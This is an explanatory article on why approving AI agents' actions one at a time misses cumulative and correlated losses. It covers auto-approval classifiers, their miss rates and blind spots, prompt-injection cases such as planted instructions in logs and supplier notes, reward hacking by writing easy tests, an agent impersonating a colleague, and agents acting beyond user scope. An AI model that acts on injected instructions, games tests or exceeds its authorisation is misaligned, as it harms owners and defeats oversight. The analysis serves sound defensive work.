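# Why Approving an AI Agent's Actions One at a Time Misses Cumulative, Correlated Exposure

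## How agent actions are approved one at a time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and ordinary software carries them out. Agents write code, issue refunds, delete files and send messages. Usually, a person or a program approves or rejects each step before it is carried out. But a series of steps that are each reasonable to approve can leave the owner with more at stake than anyone agreed to risk, and if the steps all depend on one mistaken assumption, they can all cause losses at once. Checking single steps does not measure the owner's exposure, which is the amount the owner could still lose through actions already taken or reserved.

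### From proposal to record

The model in an agent acts on the outside world only through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function and fill in its parameters. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. Anthropic's guide *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. An agent told to fix the failing tests in one file runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. A larger job can chain dozens of calls.

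From here on, "action" means a step by which an agent affects the world outside itself, so calls that only fetch information are not actions. A per-action gate is a check in which a person or program allows or refuses each proposed action by testing that action alone.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an approval system that runs on fixed rules, which the software vendor APort Technologies has released as an open specification. When an agent proposes a refund, for example, the software that runs the agent holds the call and passes it to a checking program. The program checks that the agent's credential is active and covers refunds, and that a refund policy exists. It then compares the amount with the largest single transaction the credential permits, and the currency and stated reason with lists of acceptable ones. The refund goes out only if every check passes. Otherwise,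 the agent receives a reason code, which it can use to explain the refusal. The specification also allows requests to be sent to a person, though the reference version does not yet do so. In every case, the program records the agent, the call, its parameters and the decision in a signed, timestamped entry. The median check takes 53 milliseconds.

The sample credential also lists a daily cap, five times the limit on a single transaction, but the sample refund policy never checks it. The decision function takes the call, the credential and the policy as inputs, with no separate input for what the agent has already spent that day.

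When people approve the actions, the record is much the same. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends that firms log the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the reply, the operation, the decision and any escalation. A firm can keep a complete log of this kind without ever adding up the stakes of the operations in it.

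### The gates in use

The simplest way to approve an agent's actions is a permission prompt. The agent pauses and shows a short description of its next step, which a person allows or refuses. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional prompt on 20 volunteers, who approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Many of those requests were unsafe only because of something the agent had done several steps earlier, which the prompt did not show. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends letting read-only operations through, asking one reviewer about low-risk changes, and keeping stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside communication.

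With a fixed allow-list, no person has to approve routine actions. The user or an administrator lists in advance which tools or commands may run, and software checks each proposed action against the list. The check is fast and predictable, but it is only as good as the list, and people under pressure write loose ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which is close to allowing any program.

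An automated classifier is a second model that reads the proposed action, usually with some of the surrounding conversation, and decides in the user's place whether to approve it. Like the prompts they replace, most of these classifiers rely on the text of a command rather than what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine instruction to clean up and rebuild a software project, which deletes temporary files in one folder but deletes the source code and its history in another folder where the project's build file has different contents.

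### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented classifier gate belongs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and later versions extended the default to every plan. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the software first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules, with exceptions for especially dangerous commands. It then lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review, apart from a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which by default blocks a long list of actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data outside.

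Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A quick first pass gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second pass, which reasons before it answers. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's commentary, so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of the tool calls, where hostile instructions tend to appear. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as consent.

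After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Similarly, OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and a reviewing model judges requests to step outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews.

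Both circuit breakers count refusals, so an agent whose every action is approved never trips either of them, however much those actions put at risk. Agents are also working for longer without a human involved. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most of the prompts surely concerned harmless commands, so the 97% alone is weak evidence about whether users pay attention. A controlled experiment was meant to settle that question.

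Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers also tired during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

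The result on fatigue seems solid, though there are minor doubts because the testers had none of their own code to lose and the company that paid for the study sells the product.

*Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "The finding on fatigue looks solid, with two reservations: the testers had none of their own code to lose, and the company that paid for the study sells the product."*

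In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points to the 11% that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about hidden malicious instructions. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. One engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed switches out of auto mode when working on production systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

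The experiment measured how often a reviewer caught a single bad command. Each session contained one planted command that could be recognized as bad from its text alone. The experiment did not test cumulative exposure, in which a series of commands each look reasonable but together put too much at risk.

Classifiers do much worse when the text they read doesn't state the rule that an action breaks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 143 recorded actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, such as deleting a colleague's files during a clean-up. The checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. In 132 cases, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke. When the researchers added the rules to the requests,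 the miss rates on those 132 fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. A checker likewise cannot apply a limit on total losses unless someone states it.

### Exposure, residual loss, tolerance and correlation

Suppose a shop lets an agent order stock. Each order costs $1,000, and the supplier will take back a mistaken order and refund $700. The remaining $300 is the order's residual loss, meaning what a mistaken order would cost after every available refund, repair or reversal. After twenty orders in a week, any of which could still prove mistaken, the shop's exposure is $6,000. Suppose the owner's tolerance, the total loss the owner is willing to risk over a stated period, is $2,000 a week. A gate that blocks orders above $1,000 lets all twenty through, although exposure exceeds the tolerance from the seventh order on.

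The shop's chance of losing that much depends on correlation, the degree to which actions succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0 means the orders are independent, and 1 means they all succeed or all fail. If each order has a 1-in-20 chance of being a mistake, the average loss is $300 a week in both cases, and the gate gives the same twenty approvals. With independent orders, a loss above $2,000 requires at least seven mistakes, which has a chance of about 1 in 30,000. If the agent instead takes every quantity from one spreadsheet that has a 1-in-20 chance of being wrong, the chance of exceeding the tolerance rises to 1 in 20, and the loss is then the full $6,000.

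### Two meanings of "isolated"

Critics often say that such gates judge actions in isolation, and the phrase covers two different limitations.

A gate may receive only the pending action. An allow-list with this limit must treat the twentieth order exactly like the first. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from software deployment. An agent may change a piece of code or redirect live traffic, but must not expose customers to unreviewed code. Once the code has changed, redirecting traffic to it is safe only if the code has been reviewed. An allow-list with no memory receives the same redirect request whether or not the code has changed, so it must return the same answer. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies the same limitation in traditional access control, which can separately permit reading a confidential document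 and sending an outside message, without relating one to the other.

Other gates receive the history but still judge each action separately. Claude Code's classifier receives the earlier tool calls, and Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs as well. Either might detect nineteen previous orders, but they check only whether the pending action breaks a rule and whether the user authorised it. They keep no running total of residual losses and have no tolerance to compare it with. Anthropic describes auto mode stopping a single command that would have killed processes across roughly two thousand computing units, a scale visible in the command itself. If the same effect were spread over two thousand smaller commands, stopping it would depend on the classifier detecting the pattern.

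Seeing more of an agent's history does help with some problems. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares six published safeguards by what their designs observe, from the current action alone up to labels that follow data through a whole run. In its analysis, approval of single tool calls detects none of eight kinds of violation, and the designs that observe the most detect seven. None of the eight involves exceeding a limit on total financial loss. The nearest is exceeding a limit on the total information an agent discloses.

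An approval gate that receives information only about the current action needs more input. A gate that judges each action only on its own needs a running total of possible losses, a limit on that total, and a rule that compares the two before each new action. This is the idea behind an exposure budget. Agent software already keeps some totals. For example, developers who use Anthropic's toolkit can cap the number of turns and the money spent on running the model. But neither cap tracks how much the agent's actions could lose, and an agent can place a $1,000 order using a few cents of model time.

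### Approval as a training signal

Step-by-step approval also has a counterpart in training. Reinforcement learning ordinarily adjusts a model to raise the sum of its present and future rewards, so a model can learn to take a step now because it leads to more reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), instead optimise each step only for its own reward, which combines any immediate reward with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. They designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, even when the overseer cannot detect the strategy. In one experiment, a model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that bad code passed. With MONA,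 it scored lower on the measured reward but better on independent tests. The method does not help with single-step hacks, and the researchers think it is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. They also did not design it to limit accumulated stakes. An overseer could mark down the twentieth order because of the nineteen before it, but the method does not require this, and an overseer who finds each order sensible will reward all twenty.

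## How acceptable actions add up to an unacceptable total

A gate that allows any action putting at most an amount k at risk keeps each loss to k or less. But the rule doesn't limit the number of approvals, so n approvals can put up to n times k at risk. In the stock-ordering example, k is $300, so a hundred approvals could put up to $30,000 at risk even though the gate applies its rule correctly each time.

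A total can become unacceptable because stakes add up (accumulation), because losses happen together (correlation), or because one action changes how much loss another can cause (interaction). A running total is enough to control accumulation. Controlling correlation also requires knowing which actions depend on the same thing, and controlling interaction requires knowing what earlier actions have changed.

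### Accumulation

Permission systems built for people could mostly ignore the number of actions, because people work slowly. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for tracking the risks an agent accumulates during a task. The paper points out that organisations often give employees permissions broad enough to allow serious harm. To prevent that harm, they rely on good faith, fear of consequences and the limited rate at which a person can act. Agents act at machine speed, and consequences do not deter them.

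Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case that he attributes to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). A financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. When the agent came to a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it kept trying to force a correction. Although nobody had attacked the agent, in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

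The bill averaged a little over $3 a call. A price cap on each call could have stopped the agent only if it was set at about that level, which would probably have stopped the agent's ordinary work too. Churchill argues that the company needed a ceiling on total spending that halts the agent, and that seems right as far as the bill goes. The charges were all in dollars and could be added up, so a $500 ceiling would have stopped the agent after roughly 150 calls.

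The rules in *RATION* include limits on single actions and limits across a whole task. One example allows at most $200 per transfer, which the software can check from the request alone. Another allows at most three emails in a task, which the software can check only by keeping count. Lowering the limit on each action reduces the amount at risk in each one but doesn't limit the number of actions, n, and an agent can often do the same job in more, smaller steps.

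Many agents also remember approvals, so n can grow without anyone being asked again. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines four ways agent software reuses earlier permission. For each, the researchers built up the approvals that a run of harmless tasks would leave behind. They then took a separate set of actions that a fresh installation would have asked about, and measured what share now ran without asking. That share rose quickly when the software reused approvals broadly, and more slowly when it matched them narrowly. The matching rules alone did not reliably predict the result, because it also depends on how closely future work resembles past work. Codex and another coding agent, OpenCode, produced similar curves despite matching approvals at different levels of detail.

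### Correlation

The loss reaches n times k only if everything fails. An owner who planned for that every week would let an agent do very little, so the owner also needs to know how likely a large loss is.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a week. Each has a 1% chance of losing one unit of money, and the owner wants the week's loss to stay under 10 units. The expected loss for the week is 100 × 0.01, or 1 unit, whether or not the failures are correlated, because the expected total is always the sum of the individual expected losses.

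If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An owner who approves a hundred actions, each with an acceptable 1% risk, has made some loss more likely than not. But a large loss remains very unlikely, with about a 1 in 13 million chance of losing 10 units or more.

Now suppose that all 100 actions use one price list, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that they all fail if it is. The owner loses nothing in 99 weeks out of 100, but loses 100 units in the other week, ten times the limit. The chance of losing 10 or more units is now 1%, more than 100,000 times what it was. The gate's separate checks do not reveal the difference, because each request still carries a 1% risk of losing one unit.

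The general relationship uses the variance, which is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the loss. If n equal risks each have standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their total is

n s² (1 + (n − 1) r).

The formula adds two parts. Each of the n risks contributes its own variance, s². Each risk is also correlated with each of the n − 1 others, and each of those n(n − 1) pairings contributes r s².

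When r = 0, the pairings add nothing to the variance, which is n s², so the spread is s times the square root of n. Quadrupling the number of actions only doubles the spread, because independent failures seldom bunch together. When r = 1, every action has the same outcome, so the variance is n² s² and the spread is n times s. Taking 100 actions is then equivalent to taking one action with 100 times the stake. In the example, s is about 0.1, so the spread for 100 actions is about 1 unit if failures are independent and about 10 if they share a cause.

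Even a low correlation between actions matters more as a run gets longer, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of actions. Compared with independence, a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the variance of the total over 100 actions and multiplies it by about 101 over 10,000, which makes the spread ten times as wide.

However, the spread alone does not determine how likely the owner is to breach a particular limit. Suppose the agent uses ten price lists, each feeding ten actions and each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The average correlation between two actions is then only about 0.09, and the spread is about 3 units. But one bad list costs 10 units, so the chance of losing 10 or more is 9.6%, far higher than with a single list. That is close to the highest chance possible, because losing 10 units more often than one week in ten would by itself push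 the average loss above 1 unit.

| How the 100 actions can fail | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing 10 or more | Average loss when there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 1.0 | 63% | about 1 in 13 million | 1.6 |
| In ten groups of ten | 1 | 3.1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| All together | 1 | 9.9 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

So an owner with a hard limit needs to know how many actions depend on each source, as well as how strongly actions are correlated overall. If no list feeds more than nine actions, one bad list can no longer break the limit by itself. With eleven lists feeding nine actions each and a twelfth feeding one, the chance of losing 10 or more falls from 9.6% to about 0.6%. The drop is this steep only because the groups of ten happened to match the limit exactly, but restricting how much can depend on any one cause is a general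 remedy.

A good track record is weak evidence that correlation is low. If failures were independent, the owner would see a loss in most weeks and could estimate the risk fairly soon. With one shared list and a fresh 1% chance of error each week, the owner has a 59% chance of going a year without a loss, and might reasonably respond to such a year by giving the agent more to do. A shared cause can also affect many agents at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents that all react to the same price alert.

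Correlation changes how losses are distributed but leaves the expected loss at 1 unit, so an overseer who cares only about averages needs the sum and can ignore r. A large company might take this view of small refunds if it could absorb the 100-unit week many times over. A small business that would fail after losing 10 units has to account for r as well.

### Interaction

The variance formula and the expected loss both take the possible loss from each action as fixed in advance, but when actions interact, that loss depends on what else has happened.

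Du and colleagues describe an attacker who plants an instruction in a log file that an agent reads. The instruction leads the agent to restart a service, which it has permission to do. Each restart satisfies the rule for single actions, but repeated restarts can keep the service down.

Suppose each restart takes 30 seconds. If the agent spreads 120 restarts over several months, users get 120 brief interruptions and probably notice few of them. If it carries them out back to back, users lose the service for an hour. The total downtime is the same, but a restart does more harm when the service has only just come back, or has not come back at all. A limit of, say, three restarts an hour would prevent the outage, but a monthly limit of 120 would not.

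Interaction can also make recovery harder. The supplier in the stock-ordering example may be willing to refund $700 on one mistaken order but not on twenty in the same week. If it refuses, the residual loss on each order rises from $300 to $1,000, and the exposure on all twenty rises from $6,000 to $20,000. A shop that counted all twenty orders at $300 each would therefore underestimate its exposure. Correlation makes a refusal more likely, because a shared mistake produces all twenty returns at the same time. That raises the average loss too, so it matters even to an overseer who cares only about averages. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler likewise warn that adding up separately priced actions can understate the loss when one event reduces what can be recovered from many of them.

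Sometimes every step is harmless by itself. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which a reviewer can see from the proposed action alone, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the file has an unremarkable name. Sending the file breaks the user's instruction only because the agent had earlier copied the raw rows into it.

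*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link, exposing confidential data. The link would have done no harm if the folder had held nothing confidential. A running total of risk does not help much here, because if each step scores zero when judged alone, the total is also zero. To assess the link's risk correctly, the software has to know what is in the folder at the time, which means tracking the data from step to step. Existing safeguards typically process decisions independently and so have difficulty detecting risks that build up from harmless steps, according to *PASTABench* (2026), a test of whether safeguards can anticipate harm during a task.

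Earlier actions can also reduce the harm a later one would do. Deleting a database is far less serious once the agent has made a backup and checked that it works, and placing a second order matters less if the agent has just cancelled the first. An approval process that doesn't take earlier actions into account may therefore refuse actions that those earlier steps have made safe.

Pandey and colleagues measured how often a working agent makes disclosures that each stay within what the user agreed to but together go beyond it. An agent built on an openly available model did this in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that considered the disclosures in combination eliminated the failures. The rate depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation the researchers tried, which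 they attribute to the model's own behaviour rather than to any monitor.

They also prove that for some rules, even the complete history of a run is not enough to detect a violation. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but its choice of times must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting on Tuesday morning, and the assistant offers Wednesday. In another, the user has a confidential job interview in that slot and is free at the same times, but the assistant offers Thursday. Either offer is acceptable by itself. If the reason the user was busy caused the change, the assistant has let private information influence what it discloses, and only a comparison of the two runs can reveal this.

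The rule concerns differences between runs, so any single run satisfies it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags an acceptable run therefore cannot flag anything. A monitor limited to single runs can catch violations only by also raising false alarms, for example by blocking every reply after the assistant has read the private details. When Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models the individual actions from a violation of this kind, the models approved almost all of them, but they flagged the problem when given both runs together.

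## Why an agent's actions tend to fail together

A shared price list is easy to spot as a cause of correlated failure, because anyone who knows which file the agent reads can see what depends on it. Other common causes are harder to see. One outside event can prompt many actions, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, and a reviewer who misses a fault once will often miss it again.

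### A shared trigger

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's example of fifty purchasing agents, one price alert gives every agent a reason to buy. To check whether real agents react alike, the researchers analysed 38,452 trajectories (complete records of agent runs) from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents use tools to handle requests from simulated customers. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection (hiding an instruction in material the agent reads).

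A program matched the tool calls against a fixed vocabulary and counted those that pay, refund, delete, update, send or create as external effects, which are roughly what "actions" means here. These made up 22% of all tool calls. A single run typically contained only a few, mostly near the end, so no agent produced a burst by itself.

The τ-bench analysis used the 165 tasks with at least three trials and treated each task's trials as a fleet of independent agents facing the same situation. It tested whether agents in the same fleet produced the same external effects more often than chance would explain. The baseline for chance came from shuffling effects across tasks while keeping each effect's overall frequency the same. The real fleets agreed far more than the shuffled ones, by up to 198 standard deviations. Which effect occurred depended mainly on the task and much less on the agent.

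In AgentDojo, a fleet consisted of runs that encountered the same planted instruction while working on different user tasks. Across the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of the runs in a fleet produced the same external effect. The lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that shared context drives correlated effects and that this is the common case. The traces more strongly support the first claim. Every τ-bench trial of a task starts from the same request, so capable agents ought to respond alike. If twenty agents all refund a customer who is owed a refund, they agree perfectly without causing any loss. The figure of 198 standard deviations rules out chance, but it partly reflects the amount of data and doesn't measure the strength of the agreement. A tagger that relies on vocabulary can also misclassify a call whose name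 hides its effect, and it cannot distinguish a correct payment from a mistaken one.

The AgentDojo result comes closer to measuring shared harm because an attacker chose the effect, but some runs may have sent a message because their own task required one. Similar actions also don't always lead to correlated losses. Fifty agents that buy the same component after an alert will all lose money if its price falls. If they buy unrelated products, they share the timing of their purchases but not necessarily the losses.

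### One mistaken assumption behind many steps

A single agent's early error can also be the common cause of its later failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

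In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply, all based on the false belief that Alex had received the question. This mostly wasted time, but an agent that spent 81 turns placing orders based on a false belief could get every order wrong for the same reason.

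The original mistake can be ordinary. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage? (2026)* mentions missing filters and wrong IDs, whose results later steps reuse as if they were correct. The agent's work can then be internally consistent but wrong, and a reviewer who checks only whether each new step fits the earlier ones won't catch the mistake.

Starting again may not help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again, so a second attempt would probably fail the same way.

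These numbers warrant some caution. A language model did the annotation, following a written protocol, and most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than spending money. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often an early mistake is harmless.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes cause further ones, using a simple task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell over later turns.

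The decline could have come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect, while smaller ones had become somewhat less accurate. Adding errors lowered accuracy for both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue whatever pattern they are given, including a pattern of mistakes.

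Larger models were still vulnerable to self-conditioning, but models trained to reason before answering were not. The reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were about equally accurate on turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong. Since leading agents now use reasoning models, self-conditioning probably matters less than it did in 2025.

Errors still cluster in newer agents. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs, most of which had every step labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For agents working in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the overall error rate stays roughly steady, the correlation between neighbouring steps is the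 difference between the two rates, which is about 0.37 for software engineering and 0.53 for terminal work.

Hard tasks would produce some clustering even if no error caused another. But when the researchers had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This is likely because reasoning helps a model avoid copying its mistakes but does not repair the files and settings those mistakes have already changed.

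Feedback can keep one mistake from leading to others. After a first mistake, the software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, apparently because failing tests exposed the error. The terminal agents, which had less such feedback, solved it 19% of the time. Payments and customer emails rarely come with automatic tests, so agents that handle them may perform more like the terminal agents.

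The correlations of 0.37 and 0.53 may also be too low for estimating losses. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible step based on a false premise could count as correct. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct.

### The same model in many agents

If fifty agents run on one model, each has its own conversation and random variation, but they all share the model's weaknesses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)* measures this shared error in small models making rough numerical estimates. In three of four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from different models. In the fourth, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37. Repeated answers to one question varied independently around the model's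 typical answer, but that typical answer was often wrong. Averaging more answers from the same model therefore reduces the random variation but not the shared error.

Using different models helps only partly, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that shared correct answers would not inflate the result. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

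Random picking is a weak comparison, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, including to people. But agreement on errors was also higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was higher between more accurate models too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An operator who buys the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

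*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, which accounts for how likely other models are to choose each wrong answer. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models structure their text and found that more dissimilar pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for dissimilarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The study tested models on exam-style questions, not as agents, but Tieman and Markou also cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together on a harmful effort without their operators' approval and few refused.

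People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do, at least when forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

### A reviewer who keeps missing the same fault

Suppose an agent places twenty bad orders and a reviewer catches 90% of bad orders. If each miss is independent, two orders get through on average, and the chance that all twenty do is negligible. Now suppose the reviewer always catches nine kinds of fault and never notices the tenth. If all twenty orders share one fault, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every order gets through.

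Human reviewers often have blind spots of this kind because the approval prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A second reviewer shown the same prompt would lack the same information. In the prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues, most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the evidence at all, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

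Fatigue is another common cause, because it affects every request a tired reviewer handles. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* treats attention as a limited supply that routine requests use up before a dangerous one arrives. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* adds automation bias, in which reviewers come to trust a system's output and stop forming their own view of the task.

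Unlike a human, a model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may share the agent's misconceptions. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company.

If an agent is wrong with probability p₁ and its reviewer with probability p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is

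p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as each chose the better of two responses. The three models come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, the formula gives a joint error rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if the errors were independent. In the study itself, joint errors were 7.7 times as common as they would have been if the errors were independent.

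Adding more reviewers of the same general kind does little to fix this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven families labeled how pairs of sentences relate, and their labels were compared with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. The panel carried about as much information as two independent votes.

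Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the agent's may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, so a reviewer that makes different mistakes, but more of them, can be worse than a more accurate one that is similar to the agent's model.

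These experiments used questions and claims with known answers, and none measured how often a reviewer approves a harmful action by an agent built on a similar model. Still, they give an owner good reason not to estimate the chance of a harmful action getting through by multiplying the agent's error rate by the reviewer's.

### Why the correlation is hard to measure

Ideally, an owner would estimate correlation from the agent's past losses, but large shared failures are rare. As with the single price list, a year without one is weak evidence that none will happen. Records from such periods can also make the correlation look far lower than it is.

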